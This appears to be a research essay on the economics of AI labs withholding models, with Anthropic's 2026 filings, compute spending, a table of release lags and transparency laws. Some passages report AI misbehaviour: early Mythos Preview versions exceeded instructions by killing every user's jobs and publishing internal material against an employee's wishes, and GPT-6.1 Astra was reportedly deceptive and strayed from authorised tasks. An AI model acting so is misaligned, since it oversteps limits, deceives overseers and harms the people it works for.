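Anthropic's highest-paying customers can supply the least training data under its default terms. A bank that spends $12 million a year on the API pays as much as 50,000 people with $20 monthly subscriptions, but by default Anthropic can train on the subscribers' conversations and not on the bank's. The bank's work may be what the lab most needs to see, because it involves unwritten rules, long tasks and costly mistakes.

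The clause also affects software companies that build on Claude. If Cursor sends a user's request to Claude under the standard terms, Anthropic can't train on the exchange, while Cursor can see whether the user kept Claude's edit. Anthropic can collect such records more easily through its own products for individuals. This gives it a reason to sell those products, but not necessarily to sell API access to its best model.

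A lab can still learn from business customers in other ways. The 2024 terms let Anthropic collect usage data, such as the volume of requests, that didn't include customers' content. Customers' staff can also describe a failure to the lab's engineers, who can then build a simulated task to reproduce it. But this depends on people noticing a problem and explaining it, so it will miss many of the rare failures that make large amounts of data valuable.

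The case for broad release combines two benefits, revenue and training data, but under these terms a developer may not get both from the same product. Selling to businesses brings in money, but by default the developer gets no conversations for training. A cheap or free chatbot does supply them, though it may earn little.

### Narayanan's tests in late 2026

In April 2025 Narayanan discussed with Cotra several tests of his view that AI must learn through deployment. One was whether skills learned in games or simulations would carry over to open-ended work. For programming, they largely have. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated sessions and sells it to working programmers. The Tencent model, which learned from employees, also worked well for outsiders. But these training tasks closely resembled the real ones, so the results don't show that skills learned in video games would carry over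 to work as different as practising law.

Results for general computer use are mixed. Training on virtual computers raised Yu and colleagues' agent to a score of 80.2 on shorter tasks but only 36.9 on longer ones. Labs have come close to the convincing simulation Narayanan asked for when simulating the computer, but not when simulating the person giving the instructions. His examples of skills to develop in-house, planning a wedding and drafting a legal complaint, both depend heavily on that person.

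Cotra suggested another test: a general assistant that by 2025 or 2026 could send emails and book flights without special setup, and that people would want to use. Narayanan agreed that this would be "a big shift". Agents can now do many such tasks, but the evidence on their reliability falls short of what he described. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 28.3% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, taking about 123 steps on average. If any mistake ruined a task and every step were equally risky, it would have got about 99% of steps right. The comparison left out Anthropic's Fable models, so the best agents may do better. The exam is also much harder than booking a flight, and a low score on it doesn't show that people would reject an assistant for everyday errands.

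Narayanan said he would find even a slow and expensive agent "super convincing" if it could reliably shop or plan a wedding, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. A lab could build such an agent privately, by having it make many attempts and check each one, well before the agent was cheap enough to sell.

Narayanan said he would change his mind if lab staff broadly deferred to AI, and they have also moved some way towards that. AI now does much of the coding at Anthropic and much of the research work at OpenAI, but this is a narrower role than the authority over purchasing and teams that Cotra described.

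## Whether a lab can afford to hold a model back

A lab that can do without its customers' data still needs money from customers or investors. Outsiders used to piece together the labs' finances from leaks and company announcements. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic published its accounts in its S-1, the filing for its share sale. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, extended the figures to the end of September.

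### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Its explanation, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), was that it had bought $5 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than contracts signed years ahead. It had also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%.

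Anthropic's future bills are much larger. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and data centres. According to Sacra, $447.5 billion of this falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, and almost all the rest falls due by 2045. After those 12 months, payments will therefore average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. At the third quarter's rate, sales would bring in only $68 billion a year.

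Customers have promised little of that money in advance. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) explains that many contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. The company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

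On the other hand, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If sales stopped altogether, this would cover the committed payments for about 20 months, not counting salaries. A lab that delays a new model keeps selling its old ones, so Anthropic could easily survive a delay of several months, though it couldn't let its sales stagnate for years.

Anthropic warned investors that stronger safeguards can delay releases, according to Sacra, but it also warned them about risks from internal use. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misbehaviour by these models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models. Rijo adds that Anthropic expects it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically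 accelerated progress attributable to AI". So a company that needs rapid sales growth also expects its models to become much more valuable to its own researchers.

### Most computing power already goes to research

Herrera and Kahn report that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs, such as salaries, because Sacra's numbers imply that Anthropic spent only $8.9 billion on all computing and infrastructure in those six months. If the whole $2.4 billion went to computing, about $6.5 billion of that $8.9 billion was left for research and other internal work.

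The pattern is similar at other labs and in earlier years. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports, and took figures for the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai from documents they published before going public. Longterm Wiki summarises Epoch's earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024.

| Lab and period | Research computing | Computing for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
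| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 73% |

Epoch AI noted in a later review that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for serving customers or the final training of models.

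A lab can therefore put most of its computing power into research without withholding its models. Anthropic already devotes well over half of its computing power to its own work, much as Cotra's imagined lab would, and still sells to about 40 million customers.

Those customers now pay for Anthropic's research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $13.9 billion left from its sales after the cost of serving customers, more than it spent on research and development. Its margin on serving customers was 85% (Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*). Epoch estimates that the margin was only 40% in 2025. Sales that year left $1.8 billion after serving costs, less than half of what Anthropic spent on research computing, and investors had to cover the rest.

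*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes much the same cycle as OpenAI's finance chief, in which revenue pays for the computing power that produces better AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Anthropic's computing spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

In the short run, Anthropic still has to choose between researchers and customers when it allocates computing power. *Krishna Rao* (2026), an Invest Like the Best interview with the company's finance chief, mentions daily meetings to divide computing power between model development, internal use and customers. According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Rao said the computing power Anthropic's employees use could bring in billions of dollars more if customers used it instead. Anthropic also reserves a minimum amount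 for developing models, even when it has too little for customers.

Large sales can also help researchers. Rao described buying enough computing power for the highest demand Anthropic considers likely, and moving some of it to other uses if demand is lower. A lab that plans for many customers therefore has more spare chips when those customers use less than expected.

### What a lab gains by excluding customers

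A model's usefulness in research does not by itself justify withholding it, because a lab can use the model for research while also selling access to it. Researchers and customers compete only for resources such as chips. The case for withholding therefore depends on what the lab would gain by being the only user.

For each month of delay, withholding pays if

*D* + *X* + *K* > *M* + *U* + *S*.

The terms on the left are the gains from exclusivity. *D* is the value of denying rivals use of the model, *X* is the value of preventing them from distilling it, and *K* is the extra value of the computing power that customers would have used. The terms on the right are the losses. *M* is the profit margin on lost sales, *U* is the value of the lost user data, and *S* is the damage to the lab's standing with customers, investors and staff.

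Some of these terms are probably small if the delay is short. Customers still supply data by using the older model, so *U* matters mainly when the new model can do new kinds of work. Better defences against distillation have reduced *X*. Anthropic's accounts provide enough information to estimate *M* and some evidence about *K*.

Let *R* be the lab's monthly revenue, *ℓ* the percentage by which the new model would raise it, and *m* the margin on those sales. Then

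*M* = *mℓR*.

Serving the new customers would take computing power that costs (1 − *m*)*ℓR*. Suppose that each dollar of computing power produces *v* dollars of value when researchers use it. The extra value of freeing it is then

*K* = (*v* − 1)(1 − *m*)*ℓR*,

and the cost of waiting a month, counting only money and computing power, is

*M* − *K* = *ℓR*[1 − *v*(1 − *m*)].

If research computing is worth exactly what it costs, *v* is 1 and the lab simply loses its margin.

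### One month at Anthropic's size

Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter was about $5.65 billion. If a new model raised this by 20%, it would add $1.13 billion a month. The margin on serving customers, which was 85% in the first half, is a better guide to the lost profit than the 15% adjusted operating margin, which subtracts research costs that Anthropic has to pay whether or not it releases the model. At 85%, a month's delay would cost about $960 million.

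That margin may be too high for the second half of the year, given how much Anthropic paid for short-term computing power. If the extra computing power cost twice as much, the margin would fall to 70% and the loss to about $790 million.

The 20% is an assumption, and the true figure could vary enormously between models. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have reached a critical level of ability around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Withholding a model like that for even a month or two would have been extremely expensive. A minor update might add 5% or less, and Anthropic usually gives up some revenue per task. It estimates that discounts and price cuts, including those that came with new versions, lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

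The next table shows the cost of a month's delay for different revenue increases and values of research computing. The last column is for a large model that is expensive to run.

| Lift in revenue | 85% margin, *v* = 1 | 85% margin, *v* = 4 | 40% margin, *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | costs $0.24 billion | costs $0.11 billion | gains $0.06 billion |
| 20% | costs $0.96 billion | costs $0.45 billion | gains $0.23 billion |
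| 50% | costs $2.40 billion | costs $1.13 billion | gains $0.57 billion |
| 100% | costs $4.80 billion | costs $2.26 billion | gains $1.13 billion |

At an 85% margin, a lab gains by holding a model back only if research computing is worth about 6.7 times its cost. But if it were worth that much, the lab would do better to stop selling its old models too and give their chips to researchers. Anthropic instead reserves a minimum amount of computing for research and sells much of the rest, which suggests that the first chips it gives to researchers are extremely valuable and that later ones add less.

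A shortage of computing power is therefore a poor reason to withhold a new model that earns as much per chip as the old one, but a much better reason if the new model earns less, as with a huge model that few customers would pay full price for. At a 40% margin, research computing has to be worth only about 1.7 times its cost to justify using the chips for research instead of serving customers.

Releasing a new model can instead free computing power for researchers, if the model takes less computing power to serve and customers switch to it for the work they already do. Rao said that each generation had become more capable and cheaper to serve, and that a threefold saving was now normal. But customers may then also use the model for more work. When Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models, usage rose by more than the cut alone would explain.

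### How much computing power staff need

At least for now, employees' use of AI agents takes much less computing power than customers' use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its median researcher's use at $600 a day and use at the 90th percentile at more than $7,000 a day, at the prices customers pay. The average must therefore be at least $940, since the top tenth of researchers contribute at least $700 to it and the next four-tenths at least $240. For every 1,000 researchers, that comes to at least about $20 million in a month of 21 working days.

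OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. A new model that raised revenue by 20% would bring in about $670 million more a month, over 30 times the minimum for 1,000 researchers. OpenAI could serve both those researchers and the new customers with little conflict.

This may not remain true for long. In October, Epoch found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, it would grow from $20 million to more than $670 million in just over five months. Growth will probably slow well before researchers use as much as all of OpenAI's customers do, but even a few more doublings would put internal use in serious competition with customers for chips.

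Experiments and training need far more computing power than the agents that help to run them, and researchers can quickly put spare capacity to use. OpenAI reported that in August, after finding early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities, it allowed researchers to run the model only in more secure systems. In the following week, the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers shifted capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of that drop.

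So a lab that withheld a model from customers would have no trouble using the chips it saved. The episode doesn't show how much that extra research was worth. Researchers might have moved to experiments nearly as useful as the ones they had lost, or to lower-priority ones.

### When rivals catch up

A new model raises revenue only while it is better than what rivals sell. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap averaged eight points on Epoch's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is wider in some areas, such as cyber skills, where Epoch estimated in October that the best open model was six to seven months behind.

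The leading closed labs are much closer to one another. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 between February 5 and March 5, 2026. Epoch's scores for these three models are within 1.4 points of each other, less than the uncertainty in the scores. A lab might therefore be four months ahead of any free alternative but only a few weeks ahead of its closest competitor.

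A lab that withholds a model misses out on new sales, and once a rival has an equally good model, the lab also starts to lose existing sales. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better at a task. Mowshowitz partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on customers' dislike of several Opus models when OpenAI had already released the impressive GPT-6 Astra. The Information links OpenAI's faster growth in that quarter to demand for its newer models and business products.

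Suppose Anthropic holds its new model for six months. Until rivals match it, each month of delay costs Anthropic $960 million in lost margin, as before. Once they do, assume Anthropic loses a tenth of its existing sales in the first month, two-tenths in the second, and so on.

| Lead over closest rival | Margin lost over six months | Months of real exclusivity | Cost per exclusive month |
|---|---|---|---|
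| 1 month | $8.2 billion | 1 | $8.2 billion |
| 4 months | $5.3 billion | 4 | $1.3 billion |
| 12 months | $5.8 billion | 6 | $0.96 billion |

A lab with a short lead loses the most and gains the least by holding a model back, because its rivals have an equally good one for five of the six months. The assumed losses may be too large, since Anthropic's sales still grew by 47% in a quarter when it was struggling. Smaller losses would make the first row less extreme, but in most cases it would still be the worst.

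A sensible lab with a one-month lead would release the model as soon as a rival caught up rather than wait six months, so its month of exclusive use would cost only about $960 million. To release the model that quickly, the lab must have it ready for customers, which takes staff away from research.

The lab can also sell a weaker version of the model, such as a distilled one. If that version would bring in 15 of the 20 percentage points, withholding the full model costs the remaining 5, or $240 million a month. The cost depends on how much more the lab's best model would earn than the best one it is willing to sell. A lab can keep that difference small while retaining a large advantage in research, for example by selling the restricted version that Patel suggested.

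### What the lead would have to be worth

These losses are large, but small compared with what the leading labs spend on computing. Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion a month on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, so the $960 million from releasing a model would pay for 29% more. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced labs together probably still used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so there is more capacity to buy.

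A lab that cares only about staying ahead in research can therefore either release the model and use the money to buy 29% more computing power, or keep the model from its rivals.

Suppose the new model makes research *g* times as fast, and rivals have nothing similar. As in the example of Alder and Birch, a month of exclusive use then extends the lab's lead by *g* − 1 months of work. If the lab releases the model and a rival uses it equally well, only the extra computing power sets them apart. It lets the lab do up to 29% more research, so its lead grows by at most 0.29*g*. Withholding is better if

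*g* − 1 > 0.29*g*,

which is true when *g* is above about 1.4. The model would have to make research more than 40% faster than it is with the models rivals already have.

In practice the threshold could be much lower, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, and computing power bought at short notice is expensive. If 29% more money sped up research only half as much, the threshold would fall to about 1.17. But if a model would raise revenue by 50%, the extra sales would pay for 73% more computing power. Even with the same halving, that model would have to speed up research by nearly 60%.

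This is the calculation that could most easily reverse the answer, and nobody has a good estimate of *g*. OpenAI says that agents meaningfully speed up its research, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed a researcher to intervene at least once. A better model could reduce how often that happens. But *g* measures the improvement over what rivals can already use, so a lab with close competitors can't expect it to be large unless the lab has made an unusual leap or small research advantages have built up over many months.

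A month's lost margin is also small compared with the value of the whole company. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If its leaders thought a month of exclusive use would raise the company's long-run value by 0.1%, the expected gain would roughly equal the $960 million they gave up. Someone who thinks the winner of the AI race will take nearly everything could easily expect a gain of that size.

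The same arithmetic also gives a lab a reason not to withhold a model. That valuation depends on investors' hopes of enormous future sales, so a lab that seems to have fallen behind could lose far more in value than in revenue. After early reports of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which Mowshowitz did not think showed good growth, prediction markets implied that the company had lost about 4% of its value. At a valuation of $965 billion, that is about $39 billion, or what 40 months of delay would cost in the example. Prediction markets are a rough guide, and a fall in price can quickly reverse. A lab could also limit the damage by telling investors about the model it was withholding, though it would give up some secrecy.

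### Labs with little or nothing to sell

Investors have already funded AI labs with no products, which suggests they might also support a lab that kept its best work to itself, though some people doubt this. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion that summer, before releasing its first product in October.

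These are large sums for young companies, but not for a frontier lab. At the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026, $3 billion would pay for about four weeks of computing and infrastructure. A small lab might need much less if it found a better method or could learn from what others had published, but it couldn't match the leaders' computing power for long with sums like these.

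Investors also fund labs that sell products at a heavy loss. According to Epoch, MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $314 million, while Z.ai earned $27 million in half a year and spent $312 million. Both companies still went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. OpenAI's losses are much larger. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts for 2025 that show $13 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

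OpenAI's revenue isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's because, when customers buy access through a cloud company, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment while Anthropic counts all of it (You and Bye). Even so, OpenAI clearly depends more on investors than Anthropic does. Delaying a release would add to OpenAI's already very large losses as it prepares to go public.

Investors will therefore pay for research long before it makes a profit, but they give far more to labs with sales. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. It raised most of the money after its revenue began growing at a record pace, and would probably have raised far less if it had kept Claude to itself from the start.

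A lab that already has customers has more freedom to hold a model back than one that has never sold anything. With $131 billion in the bank, Anthropic could pay for more than three years of computing at the third quarter's rate. It could use money raised on the strength of one model to keep the next one internal for a while. Its need for money limits this option over several years, as its committed payments rise, but much less over a few months.

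Shareholders would find it hard to force a release. Anthropic's founders will control a special class of shares with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can appoint a majority of the board. The law also requires the company to balance its shareholders' interests against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI. Investors who disagree with a decision to withhold a model can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones. Losing these investors would matter most to a lab whose sales were growing too slowly to pay for the computing power it had ordered.

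## How long models have been used inside, and who knew

Anthropic has enough money to keep a model internal for several months, but that doesn't show how long labs wait. Outsiders have to work that out from dates in announcements, leaks and remarks by staff. The access lag and the disclosure lag both start with a model's first internal use, but labs seldom publish that date, so the table gives the earliest date known for each model, which is sometimes the end of its training.

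| Model | Earliest known date | Public learned of it | Broad release | Stated reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Pretraining ended around August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 | Testing and improvement |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Research project existed by November 2023 | September 2024, after earlier leaks | September 2024 | None known |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Training in the first months of 2024 | June 2024 | June 2024 | None known |
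| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | In use by July 2025 | July 2025 | Months away when announced | Experimental model |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Internal use from February 24, 2026 | March 26 (leak), April 7 (announcement) | None; limited release on April 7 | Cyberattack abilities |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Outside testing weeks before launch | June 9, 2026 | June 9; withdrawn from June 12 to July 1 | US export controls |
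| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Testing weeks before the preview | June 26, 2026 | July 9 | Request from the US government |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Internal tests by September 2026 | September 28, 2026 | None | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Unreleased models behind mathematics and cryptography results (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Unknown | October to December 2026 | No date known | None known |

### The older cases

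OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck's post *How useful is the information you get* on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The access lag was probably shorter, because a freshly pretrained model can only continue a text, and most staff would have had little use for it until post-training turned it into an assistant. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the months after August 2022 as a time of testing and improving the model. OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day, so both lags ended together.

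OpenAI's o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, has the longest delay in the table. Buck counts ten months of secrecy, from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to September 2024. But Q* was an early version of the method, so staff may have had the finished model for much less time. The secrecy was also incomplete, because news reports mentioned Q* in November 2023, though they gave outsiders little idea of what it could do. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique.

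Estimates like these can be very imprecise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. The company had released one version about seven months before he wrote and an improved one about three months before. The gap between training and release was therefore two to five months if he meant the first version, or six to nine months if he meant the second.

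OpenAI announced the olympiad model's result in July 2025, so the public knew about the model months before its release. Acharya and Delaney thought labs were increasingly holding back systems well ahead of anything the public could use. The public may have heard of the olympiad model soon after staff began using it, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't disclosed when that was.

### Mythos Preview from February to July

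Anthropic has published much more about how it began using Mythos Preview internally. With earlier models, staff could start using a snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. But Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools during a 24-hour review, while a small group ran about a dozen sets of tests. One set replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. The group found no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own, and on February 24 the company opened it to wide internal use.

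The review missed the worst problems. Over the following weeks Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. A researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every user's jobs. Another version put internal technical material on a public GitHub page, against the wishes of the employee who had requested the material. Anthropic later wrote that it had not known how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff.

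The public found out about Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on March 26 that Anthropic had left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. The company's publishing software made uploads public by default. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that a small group of customers was already testing it.

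The disclosure lag was therefore 30 days. Without the leak, it would have been 42 days, the time from first internal use to the formal announcement on April 7. The draft was laid out as a web page with a publication date, so Anthropic evidently meant to announce the model.

The access lag is harder to state because Anthropic never released Mythos Preview broadly. It released a successor on June 9 as Fable 5. Anthropic found that the model underlying Fable 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests of cyberattack skill, and far better than Claude Opus 4.8. So for most kinds of work, the public waited 105 days for a model as good as the one Anthropic's staff had been using since February.

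For some kinds of work, the wait continued after June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes requests on certain topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Another safeguard sends requests for frontier AI development work, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, to an Opus model. Anthropic said it added this safeguard because it did not want to speed up other developers who might take fewer safety precautions.

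This is close to the restricted version that Patel suggested labs might sell. Customers can use the new model for almost everything except work that would help them build a rival, while Anthropic's own researchers can use it for that work too. The date of a broad release can therefore overstate how much access the public has gained, particularly for AI research. But the safeguard is narrow, and Anthropic expects it to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected.

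### Delays that the government caused

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from accessing it, which led the company to withdraw the model from everyone. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

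The Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access on July 1 (Xinhua, 2026, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*). Customers lost about 19 days of use.

This was an interruption rather than a late release. Unlike an ordinary delay in release, which leaves a lab's researchers free to keep working with the model, the order also restricted internal use, because it applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, suggests that the order may have held up internal deployment, though not development.

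OpenAI's delay that month was shorter. On June 26 it announced GPT-5.6 and gave it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for the limited release after seeing the company's plans and the models' abilities. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI began the public release on July 9, after the administration approved it. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) reports that people could use it in ChatGPT and through the API by that date.

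The government thus accounts for 13 days of GPT-5.6's access lag. The rest came before June 26. OpenAI hasn't said when it began, though the company mentions several weeks spent looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI also objected to the arrangement, writing that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default".

Outsiders may find it hard to tell how much the government contributes to later delays. In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

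### Models known only by a test or a proof

The public learned of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because OpenAI had decided not to release it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but instead released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. How widely staff used GPT-6.1 before then, or whether they still use it, isn't public.

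Other models became known through their work. On October 5 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two long-standing assumptions in computer science. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. On October 16 Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* described how an internal model had traced the origins of the unexplained numbers behind some widely used cryptographic standards. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and at the end of that month Anthropic published four papers on cryptography designed to resist quantum computers.

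Each of these announcements revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model that could do a particular thing, but none shows how long either lag was. "An internal model" could mean a system that staff had received that week or one they had been using since the summer. The phrase also doesn't show whether the October and November models were the same, or whether Anthropic later sold one of them under another name.

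Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government what they had found with unreleased models before they told the public. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) disclosed that each lab, while testing these models, had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. On December 2 the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards, and the US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency. The labs published their statement on December 5, without the methods or the names of the algorithms.

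### Why the labs waited

The stated reasons for delaying releases have changed. The delays to GPT-4 and o1 look like ordinary product development combined with commercial secrecy. In 2026 the reasons are mostly safety concerns and government restrictions. The government's role is the easiest to establish, because Anthropic and OpenAI both had products ready to sell, objected publicly, and resumed or widened sales as soon as officials allowed it.

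Mythos Preview is a mixed case. Anthropic withheld it from broad release mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks, and said its safety policy hadn't required the decision. But according to the leaked draft that Nolan described, the model was also expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. A lab short of chips would have had reason to limit such a model to a few partners even if it had been harmless. The timing fits the safety explanation fairly well, since Anthropic released an equally capable model once it had safeguards that could block the dangerous requests. The timing would also fit if Anthropic had needed those months to find more computing power.

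GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of safety overriding sales, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch while it was losing a lot of money. But the replacement followed so quickly that the decision may have cost the company little.

No lab in these cases said it waited to gain a research advantage. That is weak evidence against the motive, since a lab withholding a model to get ahead would have little reason to admit it. The case that best fits the motive is o1, an important advance that OpenAI kept quiet about for months without a known safety reason. But a simpler explanation is that the model took time to build.

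### Whether the lags have shortened

Buck thinks competition has already made long release delays rare. He thinks labs now release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, and that competition would probably keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. He estimates that inside knowledge is worth about as much as an outsider being able to see 2.5 months into the future, and the staff he asked gave a similar median answer.

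That figure is a personal guess about how useful inside information, including knowledge of training methods and company politics, is to a safety researcher. Buck already hears a lot from friends at the labs, so a member of the public would be further behind. There is a rough check on the guess. Brinton found that Anthropic's internal models were about five points ahead of its public ones, on average, during much of 2026. On Epoch AI's index, open models trailed closed ones by eight points, or four months. If the two scales are comparable, five points is also about two and a half months.

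The dates in the table support Buck only weakly. In order of release, the delays are seven months for GPT-4, ten for o1 and three and a half for Mythos-level ability, so they rose and then fell. They also aren't comparable, because the delay for GPT-4 is counted from the end of pretraining, the one for o1 from a research project and the one for Mythos-level ability from wide internal use. If OpenAI's staff couldn't do much with GPT-4 until three months after pretraining, its access lag was four months, only slightly longer than the wait for Fable 5.

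Frequent releases don't prove that labs release models soon after they start using them, either. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later. But a lab can release a model every three months and still use each one internally for six months first, because those periods can overlap. Customers can compare only the products on sale, as in the Alder example, so the leading labs could all hold their models back for six months without losing customers to one another.

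Buck expects the trend to reverse if AI research speeds up enough for one lab to pull clearly ahead. That lab would feel less pressure to release, and its staff might stop talking to outsiders. He adds that a lab could then make far more progress in the same two months.

### Counting only what became known

The table includes only models that a lab announced or somebody leaked. A model that staff used for a year and then retired without any public mention would be missing, and no search of public sources would find it.

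The bias is worst for recent months. Suppose a lab starts using a new model on the first day of each month, and announces every second model after one month and the rest after ten. In December, an outsider looks at the six models that staff began using between June and November. At most three have become public, each after one month, so the outsider concludes that the lab discloses its models within a month. The true average is five and a half months. The outsider will learn of the longer delays only the following year, if the lab keeps to its pattern.

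The table is also biased in the other direction, because people write about striking delays. It leaves out dozens of routine models that labs finished, tested and released within weeks, so it probably overstates the typical access lag among released models. Its entries show that delays of several months happen, but not how often they happen or the longest a lab could keep a model secret.

### What the law entitles outsiders to know

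Legislators wrote the main laws with products in mind. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. This seems to have required Anthropic to publish a report for the limited release of Mythos Preview in April, but not for the six weeks of internal use before it. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists such requirements among the things that could delay public releases without delaying internal use.

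SB 53 imposes some duties on developers' internal use of their models. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. It must also send the state a confidential summary of these risks every quarter, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury. The law protects staff who work on such risks if they become whistleblowers.

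New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has nearly the same provisions. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and adds a register of large developers, though the register won't include which models they use internally. It doesn't protect whistleblowers.

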